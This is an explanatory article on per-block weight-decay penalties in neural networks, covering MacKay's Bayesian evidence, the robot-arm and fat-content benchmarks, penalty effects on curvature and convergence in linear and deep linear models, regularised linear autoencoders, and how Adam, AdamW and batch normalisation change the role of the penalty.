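Here k_b is the number of parameters in block b, N is the number of target values, and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective in its probabilistic form above. The formula starts with the data misfit and the weighted norm, which training already minimises. The log-determinant of A is large when the data constrain the weights tightly. Together with the ln α_b terms, it compares the range of weights that the prior allowed with the range that remains plausible after training. MacKay uses the term "Occam factor" for the combined effect of everything except the fit to the data, after the principle of avoiding needlessly complex explanations.

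A model with one weight shows how the parts interact. Suppose the least-squares estimate is 3 with standard error 0.5. The table gives the log evidence for several prior variances, leaving out a constant common to all rows.

| Prior variance 1/α | Squared trained weight | Misfit | Weighted norm | Log-determinant and ln α terms | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 9.18 | 3.67 | 0.17 | −13.0 |
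| 1 | 5.76 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.80 | −4.4 |
| 8.75 | 8.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.79 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 8.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 3.00 | −3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.30 | −5.3 |

The squared weight rises down the table, while the evidence peaks at a prior variance of 8.75. The last two rows have almost the same trained weight, and so almost the same norm and predictions, but their evidence differs by a factor of about ten. The norm alone doesn't determine the evidence, which also depends on the prior, so MacKay counts two networks with the same architecture but different priors as different models.

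At the peak of the evidence, each block's weighted norm α_b‖θ_b‖² equals its effective number of parameters. MacKay used this condition to update the penalties during training, setting each α_b to the block's effective number of parameters divided by its squared norm. A block with large weights therefore receives a small penalty. If the weights are large only because the units of the inputs changed, the changes in ln α_b and in the log-determinant cancel, and the evidence stays the same. They don't cancel if all blocks share one α.

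The method needs no held-out data, which Bishop lists as a reason to use it when there are many penalty weights. Cross-validating ten values for each of three penalties would mean testing 1,000 combinations, each with several training runs. In his small example, a network with four hidden units fits 30 noisy points from a sine curve, and the log evidence is highest at an intermediate penalty.

### The robot arm

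MacKay's main regression test was the position of a two-jointed robot arm. The inputs are the two joint angles and the outputs are the coordinates of the hand:

$$y_1=2.0\cos x_1+1.3\cos(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=2.0\sin x_1+1.3\sin(x_1+x_2)$$

Each observed coordinate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.05. Using 200 training pairs and 200 test pairs, MacKay trained about 100 networks with 6 to 20 sigmoid hidden units, which gives them between 32 and 102 parameters. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error, so training error alone was not enough to pick out the good networks.

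MacKay first used a single penalty weight for all the parameters, and the evidence was a poor guide to test error. Many networks with low evidence did well on the test set. Their output weights were far larger than their hidden weights, which is very improbable under a prior that gives every weight the same variance. This lowered their evidence, although the large output weights did not harm their predictions.

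MacKay then divided the parameters into three blocks, each with its own penalty: the hidden weights, the hidden biases, and the output weights together with the output biases. This greatly improved the correlation between evidence and test error, which he describes as "extremely good". The grouping follows the consistency argument with two compromises. First, the biases are penalised, even though a penalty on them lets shifts in the data affect the fit. Without one, their prior would be flat, with no finite integral, and the evidence would be undefined. Second, the output biases share a penalty with the output weights, so adding a constant to all the targets can still change the fit.

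The formula also indicates how much evidence a network can gain from separate penalties. Take 16 hidden units, which give 48 hidden weights and biases and 34 output weights and biases. Suppose the data determine all of them well, with a mean square of 1 in the hidden layer and 100 in the output layer. The best shared prior variance is then the overall mean square, about 42. It is too wide for the hidden layer and too narrow for the output layer. Leaving the trained weights as they are and giving each layer its own variance raises the log evidence by

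$$\tfrac12\big(82\ln 42-48\ln 1-34\ln 100\big)\approx 75$$

This is a factor of about 10³² in the evidence, with no change in the predictions. A ratio this large means that the shared prior describes the weights badly, but it does not imply that the network with the higher evidence will have a much lower test error.

MacKay took the poor correlation under a shared penalty as a sign that his model contained a wrong assumption. His thesis recommends comparing the evidence with cross-validation to detect such assumptions. The result also counts against the plain parameter norm as a measure of complexity, since the norm too treats a large output weight and a large hidden weight as equally complex. Dividing each block's squared norm by a typical size for that block would have avoided penalising the good networks for this reason.

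In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal revisited the robot arm problem without the normal approximation. He drew weights from the posterior by simulation and averaged the networks' predictions, using 16 hidden units and the same three groups of weights. The averaged predictions had a test error of 0.00559, of which about 0.005 comes from noise in the two coordinates. Each run needed 500,000 evaluations of the full gradient.

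Neal also tried conventional training. Without weight decay, the test error fell and then rose again, so good results depended on stopping at the right time. With three weight-decay constants taken from his Bayesian runs, he did not need to stop early, and the test error came close to the Bayesian figure. He did not test a single shared constant, so his experiment supports using well-chosen penalties but does not show how much using separate ones helped.

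### Later tests and limits

The normal approximation describes the posterior near one solution and improves with more data. Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* cites MacKay for the rule that the approximation should be good with at least three training examples per weight. By that rule, it was already doubtful for the larger robot-arm networks, which had about two examples per parameter (200 for 102), although each example supplies two target values.

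Thodberg applied the method to meat industry data, using a network to predict the fat content of minced pork from its absorption of near-infrared light at 100 wavelengths. The network's inputs were ten summary variables (principal components) of each spectrum. He penalised three blocks of parameters separately: all the hidden layer's parameters, the hidden-to-output weights, and the output bias together with direct input-to-output connections. Across networks with one to eight hidden units, higher evidence was associated with lower test error.

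Thodberg then averaged the predictions of the 12 three-hidden-unit networks with the highest evidence. The average had an error 6% lower than the individual networks and 21% lower than a network trained with early stopping. He also pruned connections from networks with six hidden units. This slightly lowered the evidence and slightly raised the test error, so the evidence correctly indicated that pruning did not help.

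The data set's description, mldata's *statlib-20050214 tecator* (2010), gives the results for 172 training and 43 test samples as root-mean-square errors in percentage points of fat.

| Model | Hidden units | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 inputs | none | 2.78 |
| Early stopping, 10 inputs | 6 | 0.65 |
| Bayesian, 10 inputs | 3 | 0.52 |
| Bayesian with one penalty per input, 13 inputs | not stated | 0.36 |

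The last row uses automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives the weights leaving each input their own penalty. If an input is irrelevant, the evidence is highest when its penalty is very large, which shrinks its weights towards zero. Consistency also requires this grouping when inputs have different units. It is hard to attribute the gain to the penalties alone, because the number of inputs also changed. Likewise, the Bayesian network with three hidden units differs from the early-stopped one in size as well as in its penalties.

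*Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (2024) treats each parameter as its own group, with a separate prior variance, and uses the model evidence to decide which weights to remove.

Penny and Roberts (1999), in *Bayesian neural networks for classification*, tested the framework on four synthetic and four real classification problems. They set a stricter condition, that choosing a network by its evidence was defensible only with five to ten times as many training examples as weights. They noted that cross-validation is a workable alternative with that much data. ARD helped only in networks with many hidden units on data with many irrelevant variables. Averages over several Bayesian networks classified about as accurately as the best competing methods and needed little human intervention. The study did not cover regression, but if the same condition applied to the robot arm, only networks with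 up to seven hidden units would meet it.

Even where the approximation holds, the link between the evidence and test error is empirical, and MacKay wrote that no theoretical connection had yet been established. He compared the evidence with John Moody's generalised prediction error, which estimates test error by adding a multiple of the effective number of parameters to the training error. Moody's estimate assumes that test inputs fall exactly where the training inputs did, which fails for very flexible models, and MacKay found that it did not always predict generalisation well.

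Modern networks usually have more parameters than examples, far outside the range that either rule allows. The evidence is nevertheless back in use, and *laplax* (2025), a software package for Laplace approximations, presents it as an important tool for model selection. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) gives several reasons for caution. The approximation covers only one of the many separate peaks in a large network's posterior. Practical versions also simplify the matrix A, which moves the estimate further from the true evidence. The formula penalises a large number of parameters heavily even if the learned function is simple, and the paper shows cases in which it disagrees with generalisation in large networks.

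*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same objections, and also that the approximation is sensitive to the prior variance, but it still considers the evidence a reasonable way to select among deep networks. This sensitivity is the robot-arm problem again. If every architecture receives the same prior variance, the comparison between them partly reflects how well that variance suits each one.

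## Why do the penalty weights change the solution and the speed of training?

Giving each group of weights its own penalty, as MacKay did for the robot arm, moves the minimum of the training objective and changes how many steps gradient descent needs to reach it. These effects are easy to confuse because a penalty can speed up training just by moving the minimum closer to the starting weights. In ridge regression, exact formulas separate the two effects. A model with only two weights is enough to show what changes when a network has a second layer.

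### Curvature in ridge regression

Suppose a linear model has two blocks of one weight each, and that the two features have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Write h_b for the mean square of the feature in block b and β̂_b for its least-squares estimate. Up to a constant, the training error plus the penalty is

$$J(\beta)=\sum_b\Big[h_b\,(\beta_b-\hat\beta_b)^2+\lambda_b\,\beta_b^2\Big]$$

The second derivative of the objective along block b is 2(h_b + λ_b). Apart from the factor of 2, which is the same in every direction, this is the curvature of the data loss plus the penalty weight.

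A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along block b by 1 − 2η(h_b + λ_b). If η is too large for the steepest block, this factor falls below −1 and training diverges. The steepest block therefore limits the step size, and the steps it allows are far too small for the flattest block. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures this mismatch. With the best fixed step, the distance in the worst direction is multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, so cutting it by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes about κ/2 steps.

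In this example, the two blocks have curvatures 100 and 0.01. For different penalty weights, the table shows the condition number and the fraction h_b/(h_b + λ_b) of each least-squares estimate that remains under the penalty.

| Penalty on the strong block | Penalty on the weak block | Condition number | Strong estimate kept | Weak estimate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
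| 1 | 0 | 10,100 | 99% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 99% | 1% |

A penalty weight of 1 on the weak block alone cuts the steps needed per factor of e from about 5,000 to about 50, but it shrinks that block almost to zero. The same penalty on the strong block slows training very slightly.

Much of the gain in speed comes from the change in the solution. If training starts with both weights at zero, the penalty has no slope there, so the weak weight starts moving at the same speed with or without it. The penalised weight never gets ahead of the unpenalised one, but it stops after 1% of the distance. Stopping there raises the training error by about 0.01 times the square of the unpenalised estimate β̂_b, which is 0.01 if the estimate is 1 and 1 if it is 10. If the estimate was mostly noise, the shrinkage lowers the test error.

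Changing the units of a feature can speed up training without changing the predictions at the minimum. Multiplying the weak feature by 100 raises its curvature from 0.01 to 100, which brings the condition number to 1 if there is no penalty. If the block has a penalty, its penalty weight must also grow 10,000-fold to keep the same predictions, as in the switch from metres to centimetres. In a linear model, it is therefore better to speed up training by rescaling the features, and the penalty weights can be chosen for their effect on the predictions.

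### Two weights in a row

The smallest model with two layers multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. With a single training input of 1 and a positive target y, the penalised loss is

$$F(a,b)=(ab-y)^2+\lambda_a a^2+\lambda_b b^2$$

The earlier example of a single unit had one penalty weight λ for both layers, and its best prediction was y − λ. With two penalty weights, applying the inequality used there to √λ_a·a and √λ_b·b gives

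$$\lambda_a a^2+\lambda_b b^2\;\ge\;2\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b}\;|ab|$$

The two sides are equal exactly when λ_a a² = λ_b b². Write p for the product ab and μ for √(λ_aλ_b). The cheapest way to produce p then costs 2μ|p|, so the best p minimises (p − y)² + 2μp. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=y-\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b}$$

if y exceeds μ, and p = 0 otherwise. Only the product of the penalty weights affects the function. Their ratio determines how a and b divide the work, because the balance condition λ_a a² = λ_b b² together with ab = p gives

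$$a^2=p\,\sqrt{\lambda_b/\lambda_a},\qquad b^2=p\,\sqrt{\lambda_a/\lambda_b}$$

Take y = 1.01 and four pairs of penalty weights whose product is always 0.0001. The fitted product is 1 in every case.

| λ_a | λ_b | a | b | Squared norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 10.1 | 2,600 |
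| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 255,000 |

The four models make identical predictions, yet their squared norms differ by a factor of 50 and their condition numbers by a factor of 2,550. A plain parameter norm would rank the last model as by far the most complex, but the weighted norm λ_a a² + λ_b b² is 0.02 in every row.

The condition numbers come from the second derivatives of F at the minimum, which are 2b² + 2λ_a for a, 2a² + 2λ_b for b, and 2(2p − y) for the mixed derivative. The curvature along each weight depends mainly on the size of the other weight, so a large b makes the loss curve sharply in a. For the first row, the matrix of second derivatives has 2.02 on the diagonal and 1.98 off it, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0.04. For the last row, the diagonal entries are 202 and 0.0202, and the eigenvalues are about 202 and 0.00079.

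Using the balance condition, one can work out the product and the sum of the two eigenvalues for any pair of penalty weights:

$$\text{product}=16\,\mu\,p,\qquad \text{sum}=2\,(a^2+b^2+\lambda_a+\lambda_b)$$

The product depends only on the target and μ, so it is the same for all four models. The sum grows with the squared parameter norm. When the eigenvalues are far apart, the condition number is close to the square of their sum divided by their product:

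$$\kappa\approx\frac{(a^2+b^2+\lambda_a+\lambda_b)^2}{4\mu p}$$

For a given function, equal penalty weights therefore give both the smallest norm and the fastest convergence in this model. With equal weights and p larger than λ, the condition number is p/λ, so it roughly doubles when the penalty is halved.

As with a change of units, this freedom also applies to ReLU networks with unpenalised biases, but not to MacKay's sigmoid networks. His separate penalties could therefore change the functions those networks learned.

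If one of the penalty weights is zero, the objective has no minimum. Suppose λ_b = 0 and λ_a = 0.01. Setting b = y/a fits the target exactly and leaves a loss of 0.01a². With a = 0.1 and b = 10.1 the loss is 0.0001, and with a = 0.01 and b = 101 it is 0.000001. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot reach it, because that would require a = 0 and ab = 1.01. As the loss approaches zero, a shrinks towards zero and b grows without limit. The penalty therefore leaves the best achievable function unchanged but drives the parameter norm up.

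This can happen when a practitioner applies weight decay to the hidden weights of a ReLU network but not to the output weights. Leaving out only the biases does not cause it, because shrinking the incoming weights would still require larger outgoing weights, which are also penalised.

### Why the norm keeps drifting

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the two-weight model it reads

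$$\frac{da}{dt}=-2(ab-y)\,b-2\lambda_a a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-2(ab-y)\,a-2\lambda_b b$$

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b and subtracting makes the terms that come from the data cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(a^2-b^2)=-4\,(\lambda_a a^2-\lambda_b b^2)$$

Fitting the data does not change the imbalance a² − b². Without penalties, the imbalance keeps its initial value, so part of the final norm comes from the initialisation. With penalties, it changes at a rate set by the penalty weights, which are usually small, and it stops changing only when λ_a a² = λ_b b².

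With equal penalty weights, the imbalance decays as e^(−4λt), which gives a time constant of 25 for λ = 0.01. Near the balanced solution, an error in the product ab decays as e^(−4t), with a time constant of 0.25. These decay rates, 0.04 and 4, are the two eigenvalues in the first row of the table. The slow direction runs along the curve ab = p, where the function does not change.

Suppose training starts at a = 3 and b = 1/3, so their product is already 1, with y = 1.01 and both penalty weights set to 0.01.

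| Time t | Squared norm | Prediction ab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.0077 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 1.0048 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.0014 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0000 |

Between t = 1 and t = 100 the prediction changes by less than 1%, while the squared norm falls by more than three quarters. If a run stops when the loss looks flat, the recorded norm therefore depends on the stopping time. This example can't show whether test error follows such late changes in the norm, because the function stays almost the same throughout.

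Unequal penalty weights slow the drift and can also make the norm rise. If training starts at a = b = 1, the solution for penalty weights (0.01, 0.01), but uses (1, 0.0001), the large penalty on a pulls it down quickly, and the prediction drops from 1 to about 0.65 before t = 1. Then b grows to compensate, and the prediction recovers to 0.91 at about t = 14 and 0.97 at about t = 90. It approaches 1 only as the squared norm climbs from 2 towards 100, even though both layers have weight decay. At the minimum, only the product of the penalty weights affects the function, but a run that stops earlier can give a different function for each ratio of penalty weights.

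The same law gives the speed at which the weights run away when one layer has no penalty. With λ_b = 0, the difference b² − a² grows at the rate 4λ_a a². Once b is large, a is close to y/b, so b² grows at a rate of about 4λ_a y²/b², which gives

$$b^2\approx y\,\sqrt{8\lambda_a t}$$

For λ_a = 0.01 and y = 1.01, b² is about 29 at t = 10,000 and about 286 at t = 1,000,000. This growth is slow enough to be mistaken for convergence. It is also limited in practice, because gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the curvature 2b² exceeds 2/η, which for η = 0.01 means b² above 100.

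Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, found the same pattern in a larger model. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer, and theirs has n extra square linear layers in the middle. They analysed gradient descent near a solution for a fully linear version. All the weight matrices share one "collective" mode of decay, and both its rate and the rate at which the error falls are proportional to 2 + n. Without weight decay, other directions have an eigenvalue of zero, and training never moves the weights along them. Adding weight decay makes those eigenvalues negative, so the weights decay along these directions too. In both models, the penalty alone determines whatever the fit to the data leaves undetermined.

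### Deeper linear networks

A linear network with L layers computes a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied the problem of making this product match a target matrix Y, with a separate penalty weight for each layer:

$$\|W_L\cdots W_1-Y\|_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\|W_l\|_F^2$$

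Training a linear network under squared loss takes this form when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning the features are uncorrelated and equally spread. When L = 2 and each matrix is a single number, this is the two-weight model.

The analysis begins by multiplying each layer by √λ_l. This turns the problem into one with a single shared penalty weight, equal to the product of all the λ_l, and a rescaled target. The function at the minimum therefore depends on the penalty weights only through their product, at any depth. The first theorem shows that at every critical point, where the gradient is zero, the layers have the same singular values up to a factor of 1/√λ_l, so λ_l‖W_l‖² is the same for all layers. This balance condition holds at saddle points as well as at minima.

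At depth two, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, a point from which the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes strict saddles. Chen and colleagues proved that networks of depth three or more can also have spurious local minima, which are lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall.

Suppose a model predicts w₁w₂w₃ for a target y, with a penalty weight of 1 on each of the three weights. Near zero, the gradient from the data on one weight is proportional to the product of the other two, while the gradient from the penalty is proportional to the weight itself. When all three weights are small, the penalty gradient is larger, so zero is always a local minimum. With only two weights, both gradients are proportional to the size of the weights, and the data gradient is larger whenever y exceeds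 the penalty strength μ.

Using the same inequality as before, extended to three terms, the cheapest way to produce a positive product p costs 3p^(2/3). The objective becomes (p − y)² + 3p^(2/3), and its shape depends on the target:

| Target y | Local minima | Global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.755 | zero only | zero |
| between 1.755 and 2 | zero and a positive product | zero |
| above 2 | zero and a positive product | the positive product |

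For y = 3, the positive minimum is at p ≈ 2.24, where the loss is 5.7, compared with 9 at zero. Gradient descent reaches this minimum if all three weights start at 0.4. If they start at 0.3, the penalty shrinks them to zero and the model predicts zero, even though the positive minimum has a much lower loss. The threshold between the two outcomes is a starting value of 0.34.

Smaller penalties shrink the range of initial weights that collapse, and more layers widen it. With penalty weights of 0.01 and the same target, the weights collapse if they start below about 0.003 at depth three, about 0.06 at depth four and about 0.49 at depth ten. A penalty that is harmless in a shallow network can therefore stop a deep one from learning if the initial weights are small.

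For matrices, the network can likewise fit or leave out each singular value of the target. Chen and colleagues showed that a critical point is a local minimum only if the network fits the largest singular values and leaves out the rest. With penalty weights of 1, three layers, and a target with singular values 3, 2.5 and 1.9, all three singular values are above 1.755, so there are local minima that fit none of them, only the first, the first two, or all three. The global minimum fits the first two, since 1.9 is below 2. A point that fits 2.5 and leaves out 3 is a strict saddle, because rotating the fitted direction towards the direction of the larger singular value lowers the loss.

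The exceptional cases come from the border at which the second local minimum appears. If the product of the penalty weights takes exactly the value that puts one of the target's singular values on this border, there is a non-strict saddle. This is a point that is neither a minimum nor a place where the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent may get stuck at it. At depth three, the exceptional value for a singular value y_i works out as

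$$\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3=\frac{27}{256}\,y_i^4$$

For any other product, each critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. Combined with the authors' earlier work, and under a mild condition on the layer widths, this implies that gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, and that the error eventually falls by a constant factor per step. The result doesn't determine which local minimum gradient descent reaches, and the condition number still determines how close the constant factor is to 1. Nobody is likely to choose an exceptional value by accident, so the spurious minima matter more in practice.

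To illustrate the result, Chen and colleagues built examples for four layers with hidden width 5, a target of size 20 by 10, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 on every layer. The loss was 39.47 at a global minimum, 59.31 at a spurious one and 289.07 at a strict saddle. Five hidden units can fit only five of the target's ten singular values, so even the lowest loss is far from zero. The surface around both minima looked like a bowl, so examining only the neighbourhood of the worse one would not reveal that it was spurious. They did not train any networks, so the examples do not show how often gradient descent ends up at a spurious minimum.

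Kamber and Parhi (2026) proved in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that when all layers share one penalty weight, all global minima for a given target compute the same product matrix, and so the same function. The exceptions are a set of targets that a randomly drawn matrix falls in with probability zero. These targets have a singular value for which the loss is the same whether the model fits it or leaves it out. For example, when y = 2 in the three-weight model, p = 0 and p = 1 both give a loss of 4.

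Outside these exceptions, each layer also has the same Frobenius norm at every global minimum. The rescaling argument of Chen and colleagues extends this to separate penalty weights, with λ_l‖W_l‖² in place of the squared norm. The target and the penalties therefore determine the parameter norm at a global minimum of such a network.

Kamber and Parhi also found the penalty above which the minimum becomes zero. In the three-layer case with a penalty weight g on each layer, this happens when the target's largest singular value is less than 2g^(3/4). They checked the threshold by training three- and four-layer models on random matrices for 5,000 steps. Because of the spurious minima, an ordinary run may miss the global minimum even though it is unique, so they had to search extensively for good training settings at each penalty level.

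For single numbers in place of matrices, they derived all the curvatures at a non-zero minimum. With L layers, a penalty weight of g each, and weights of common size w, L − 1 of the eigenvalues are 4g and the remaining one is

$$2L\,w^{2L-2}-(2L-4)\,g$$

For a target of 1.01 and g = 0.01, the fitted product is 1 at every depth, and the condition number is 100 for two layers, about 150 for three and 199 for four. Depth alone therefore slows the last stage of training, but much less than unequal penalty weights do.

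Since the eigenvalues are the same at every global minimum, Kamber and Parhi conclude that all the global minima of this model are equally flat. Some researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, but flatness cannot distinguish between these minima. Across different penalty ratios, flatness can vary widely without changing the predictions. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue is 4 for one pair of penalties and 202 for another, but the predictions are identical.

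Deep linear layers tend to fit only a few directions, which can be useful. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 20-dimensional data with only five underlying dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder used every direction in its middle layer. Adding linear layers and weight decay reduced all but the five largest singular values of that layer to about 10⁻¹⁶, zero to machine precision.

### One penalty for each latent dimension

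Penalty weights can also differ within a layer. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each unit of an autoencoder's middle layer, or latent dimension, its own penalty weight. Their network is linear. An encoder W₁ compresses each input x to k numbers, and a decoder W₂ tries to rebuild x from them:

$$\frac1n\,\|X-W_2W_1X\|_F^2+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\Big(\|\text{row } i \text{ of } W_1\|^2+\|\text{column } i \text{ of } W_2\|^2\Big)$$

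with 0 < λ₁ < … < λ_k. The best compression keeps the first k principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary most. Without a penalty, the network finds the space that these components span but not the components themselves, because inserting any invertible matrix after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the output unchanged. A shared penalty narrows this freedom to rotations and reflections, since these do not alter the norms.

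Giving each latent dimension a different penalty weight removes the remaining freedom, apart from the sign of each component. Bao and colleagues proved that at every global minimum, latent dimension i holds the i-th principal component, provided the largest penalty weight is smaller than the k-th variance. They also proved that there are no spurious local minima. The components are ordered this way because those with the most variance keep the longest weight vectors, so the loss is lowest when they occupy the dimensions with the smallest penalty weights.

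Suppose two components have variances σ₁² = 5 and σ₂² = 1, with penalty weights λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.5. At the minimum, the squared length of the weights for component i is 1 − λ_i/σ_i², which gives 0.98 and 0.5. The penalty, counting encoder and decoder, is 2(0.1 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70. Swapping the two components between the latent dimensions doesn't change the reconstruction but raises the penalty to 1.08. Gradient descent favours the first arrangement only because of this difference.

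This explains why training is slow. Write ν_i for the squared length 1 − λ_i/σ_i². When the network rotates dimensions i and j into each other, the curvature of the loss is

$$\frac{(\nu_j-\nu_i)(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}{\nu_i+\nu_j}$$

which contains the difference between two penalty weights multiplied by the difference between two lengths. All k penalty weights have to fit between 0 and the smallest retained variance σ_k². The more latent dimensions there are, the closer some neighbouring weights must be, and the flatter the loss becomes along the corresponding rotation. Rescaling the first component, in contrast, always has a curvature of at least 2(σ₁² − σ_k²). Combining the two, Bao and colleagues showed that the condition number exceeds

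$$2(k-1)\,\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}\Big)\,\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\Big(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\Big)$$

If the variances are the whole numbers from k down to 1, this simplifies to (k − 1)³(k − 2)/k.

| Latent dimensions k | Variances | Lower bound on the condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 1 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 583 |
| 20 | 20 to 1 | 6,173 |

Doubling k multiplies the bound by more than ten at these sizes, and by about eight when k is large. These figures are optimistic because they assume the best penalty weights, and choosing those requires knowing the variances in advance. Bao and colleagues also found that the penalty weights that are best near the minimum can slow earlier training.

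In their experiments, the network quickly found the right space, and the reconstruction error dropped. It then spent far longer rotating towards the individual components, with hardly any change in the loss. On MNIST with 20 latent dimensions, networks with a shared penalty never found the individual components, and those with separate penalties found them slowly under gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, they counted the passes through the data that a network needed to reach a fixed degree of alignment, for k between 2 and 500. Separate penalties scaled badly with k, and for large k the networks did not reach that alignment within 50,000 passes, even with Adam, which had helped on the smaller problems.

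This slow phase cannot be seen in the parameter norm either. Rotating the latent dimensions leaves the Frobenius norms of the encoder and decoder unchanged, so the plain norm stays constant while the weights move. Only the weighted norm, which weights each dimension by its own λ_i, still falls. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the norm drifted while the function stayed almost fixed.

Bao and colleagues showed that training is slow because it uses penalties to steer the rotation, not because the task is hard for an iterative method. Their alternative, the rotation augmented gradient, replaces the penalties with a small rotation of the latent dimensions, added to the usual gradient update at each step. It calculates the rotation from the correlations between the latent values, which are zero when each dimension holds its own component. The encoder and decoder rotate in opposite senses,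 so in the limit of small steps the rotation does not affect the reconstruction error. Near the solution, the remaining correlations shrink at a rate equal to the smallest gap between the variances, and there are no penalty weights to slow this. In the experiments, the method reached the components faster than separate penalties under gradient descent with momentum, and it worked much better with large k.

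## What changes with Adam and with normalised layers?

The exact results on penalty weights assume gradient descent with one step size for all parameters, and layers whose output grows with their weights. Neither assumption holds for most large networks. Adam gives each parameter its own step size. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size, which cancels the effect of the weights' size on the function.

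### The penalty under Adam

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Write s for √v, the typical gradient size. Leaving out small corrections, the step is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{s}$$

Suppose we add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training error. Each gradient gains a term λθ, and Adam divides this term by s along with the rest:

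$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{s}\Big)\theta-\eta\,\frac{m_{\text{data}}}{s}$$

A parameter with gradients of size 10 therefore shrinks 100 times more slowly than one with gradients of size 0.1, even with the same λ. If a weight doesn't affect the data loss, its only gradient is λθ. Adam divides that gradient by its own size, so the weight moves towards zero by about η per step, almost regardless of λ. The exponential decay that Krogh and Hertz derived for such weights no longer holds.

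Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately. Their version of Adam is AdamW:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{s}$$

Decoupled weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step. The original formulation uses a shrink factor of 1 − λ, whereas PyTorch multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. At a learning rate of 0.001, a PyTorch coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.0001 in the original formulation.

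However, shrinking all weights at the same rate doesn't penalise them equally. Suppose that η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and that two weights each add (θ − θ̂)² to the training error but have typical gradient sizes fixed at 10 and 0.1, perhaps because the first has noisier gradients.

| | Gradient size 10 | Gradient size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with a penalty: share of the weight removed per step | 0.001% | 0.1% |
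| AdamW: share removed per step | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Adam with a penalty: share of θ̂ kept at the end | 95% | 95% |
| AdamW: share of θ̂ kept at the end | 67% | 99.5% |

Adam with a penalty approaches the minimum of the penalised objective at a different speed for each weight. AdamW shrinks all weights at the same relative rate but stops at a different point, where the data gradient equals −λsθ and the step is therefore zero. That point minimises the training error plus (λ/2)Σs_iθ_i², so each weight has its own penalty coefficient, proportional to its gradient size. Loshchilov and Hutter proved this for fixed s. In practice Adam updates s at every step, so the result is only a guide.

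AdamW also removes only part of the dependence on units that MacKay criticised. Switching the inputs from metres to centimetres cuts the ordinary penalty on the same function 10,000-fold, but it cuts the penalty implied by AdamW only 100-fold, because the gradients grow 100-fold.

The evidence for AdamW came from image classification. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10 under three learning-rate schedules, and decoupled decay gave lower test error than L2 regularisation under all three. Across their experiments, the relative improvement in test error was about 15%. The best decay coefficient also depended less on the learning rate, which made both easier to tune. Loshchilov and Hutter did not compare the norms of the trained networks.

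### When the function ignores the size of the weights

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a unit's weighted sum w·x, divides by the batch standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Doubling w doubles the sum, its mean and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that a penalty on w makes the weights smaller without making the function simpler.

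The penalty still affects training, because the size of w sets how far each step turns it. If the function is the same at w and 2w, its slope at 2w is half as steep. A gradient step there is half as long, on a vector twice as long, so its relative effect is a quarter. In general, the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

Under Adam, which corrects for the size of the gradient, it is η/‖w‖.

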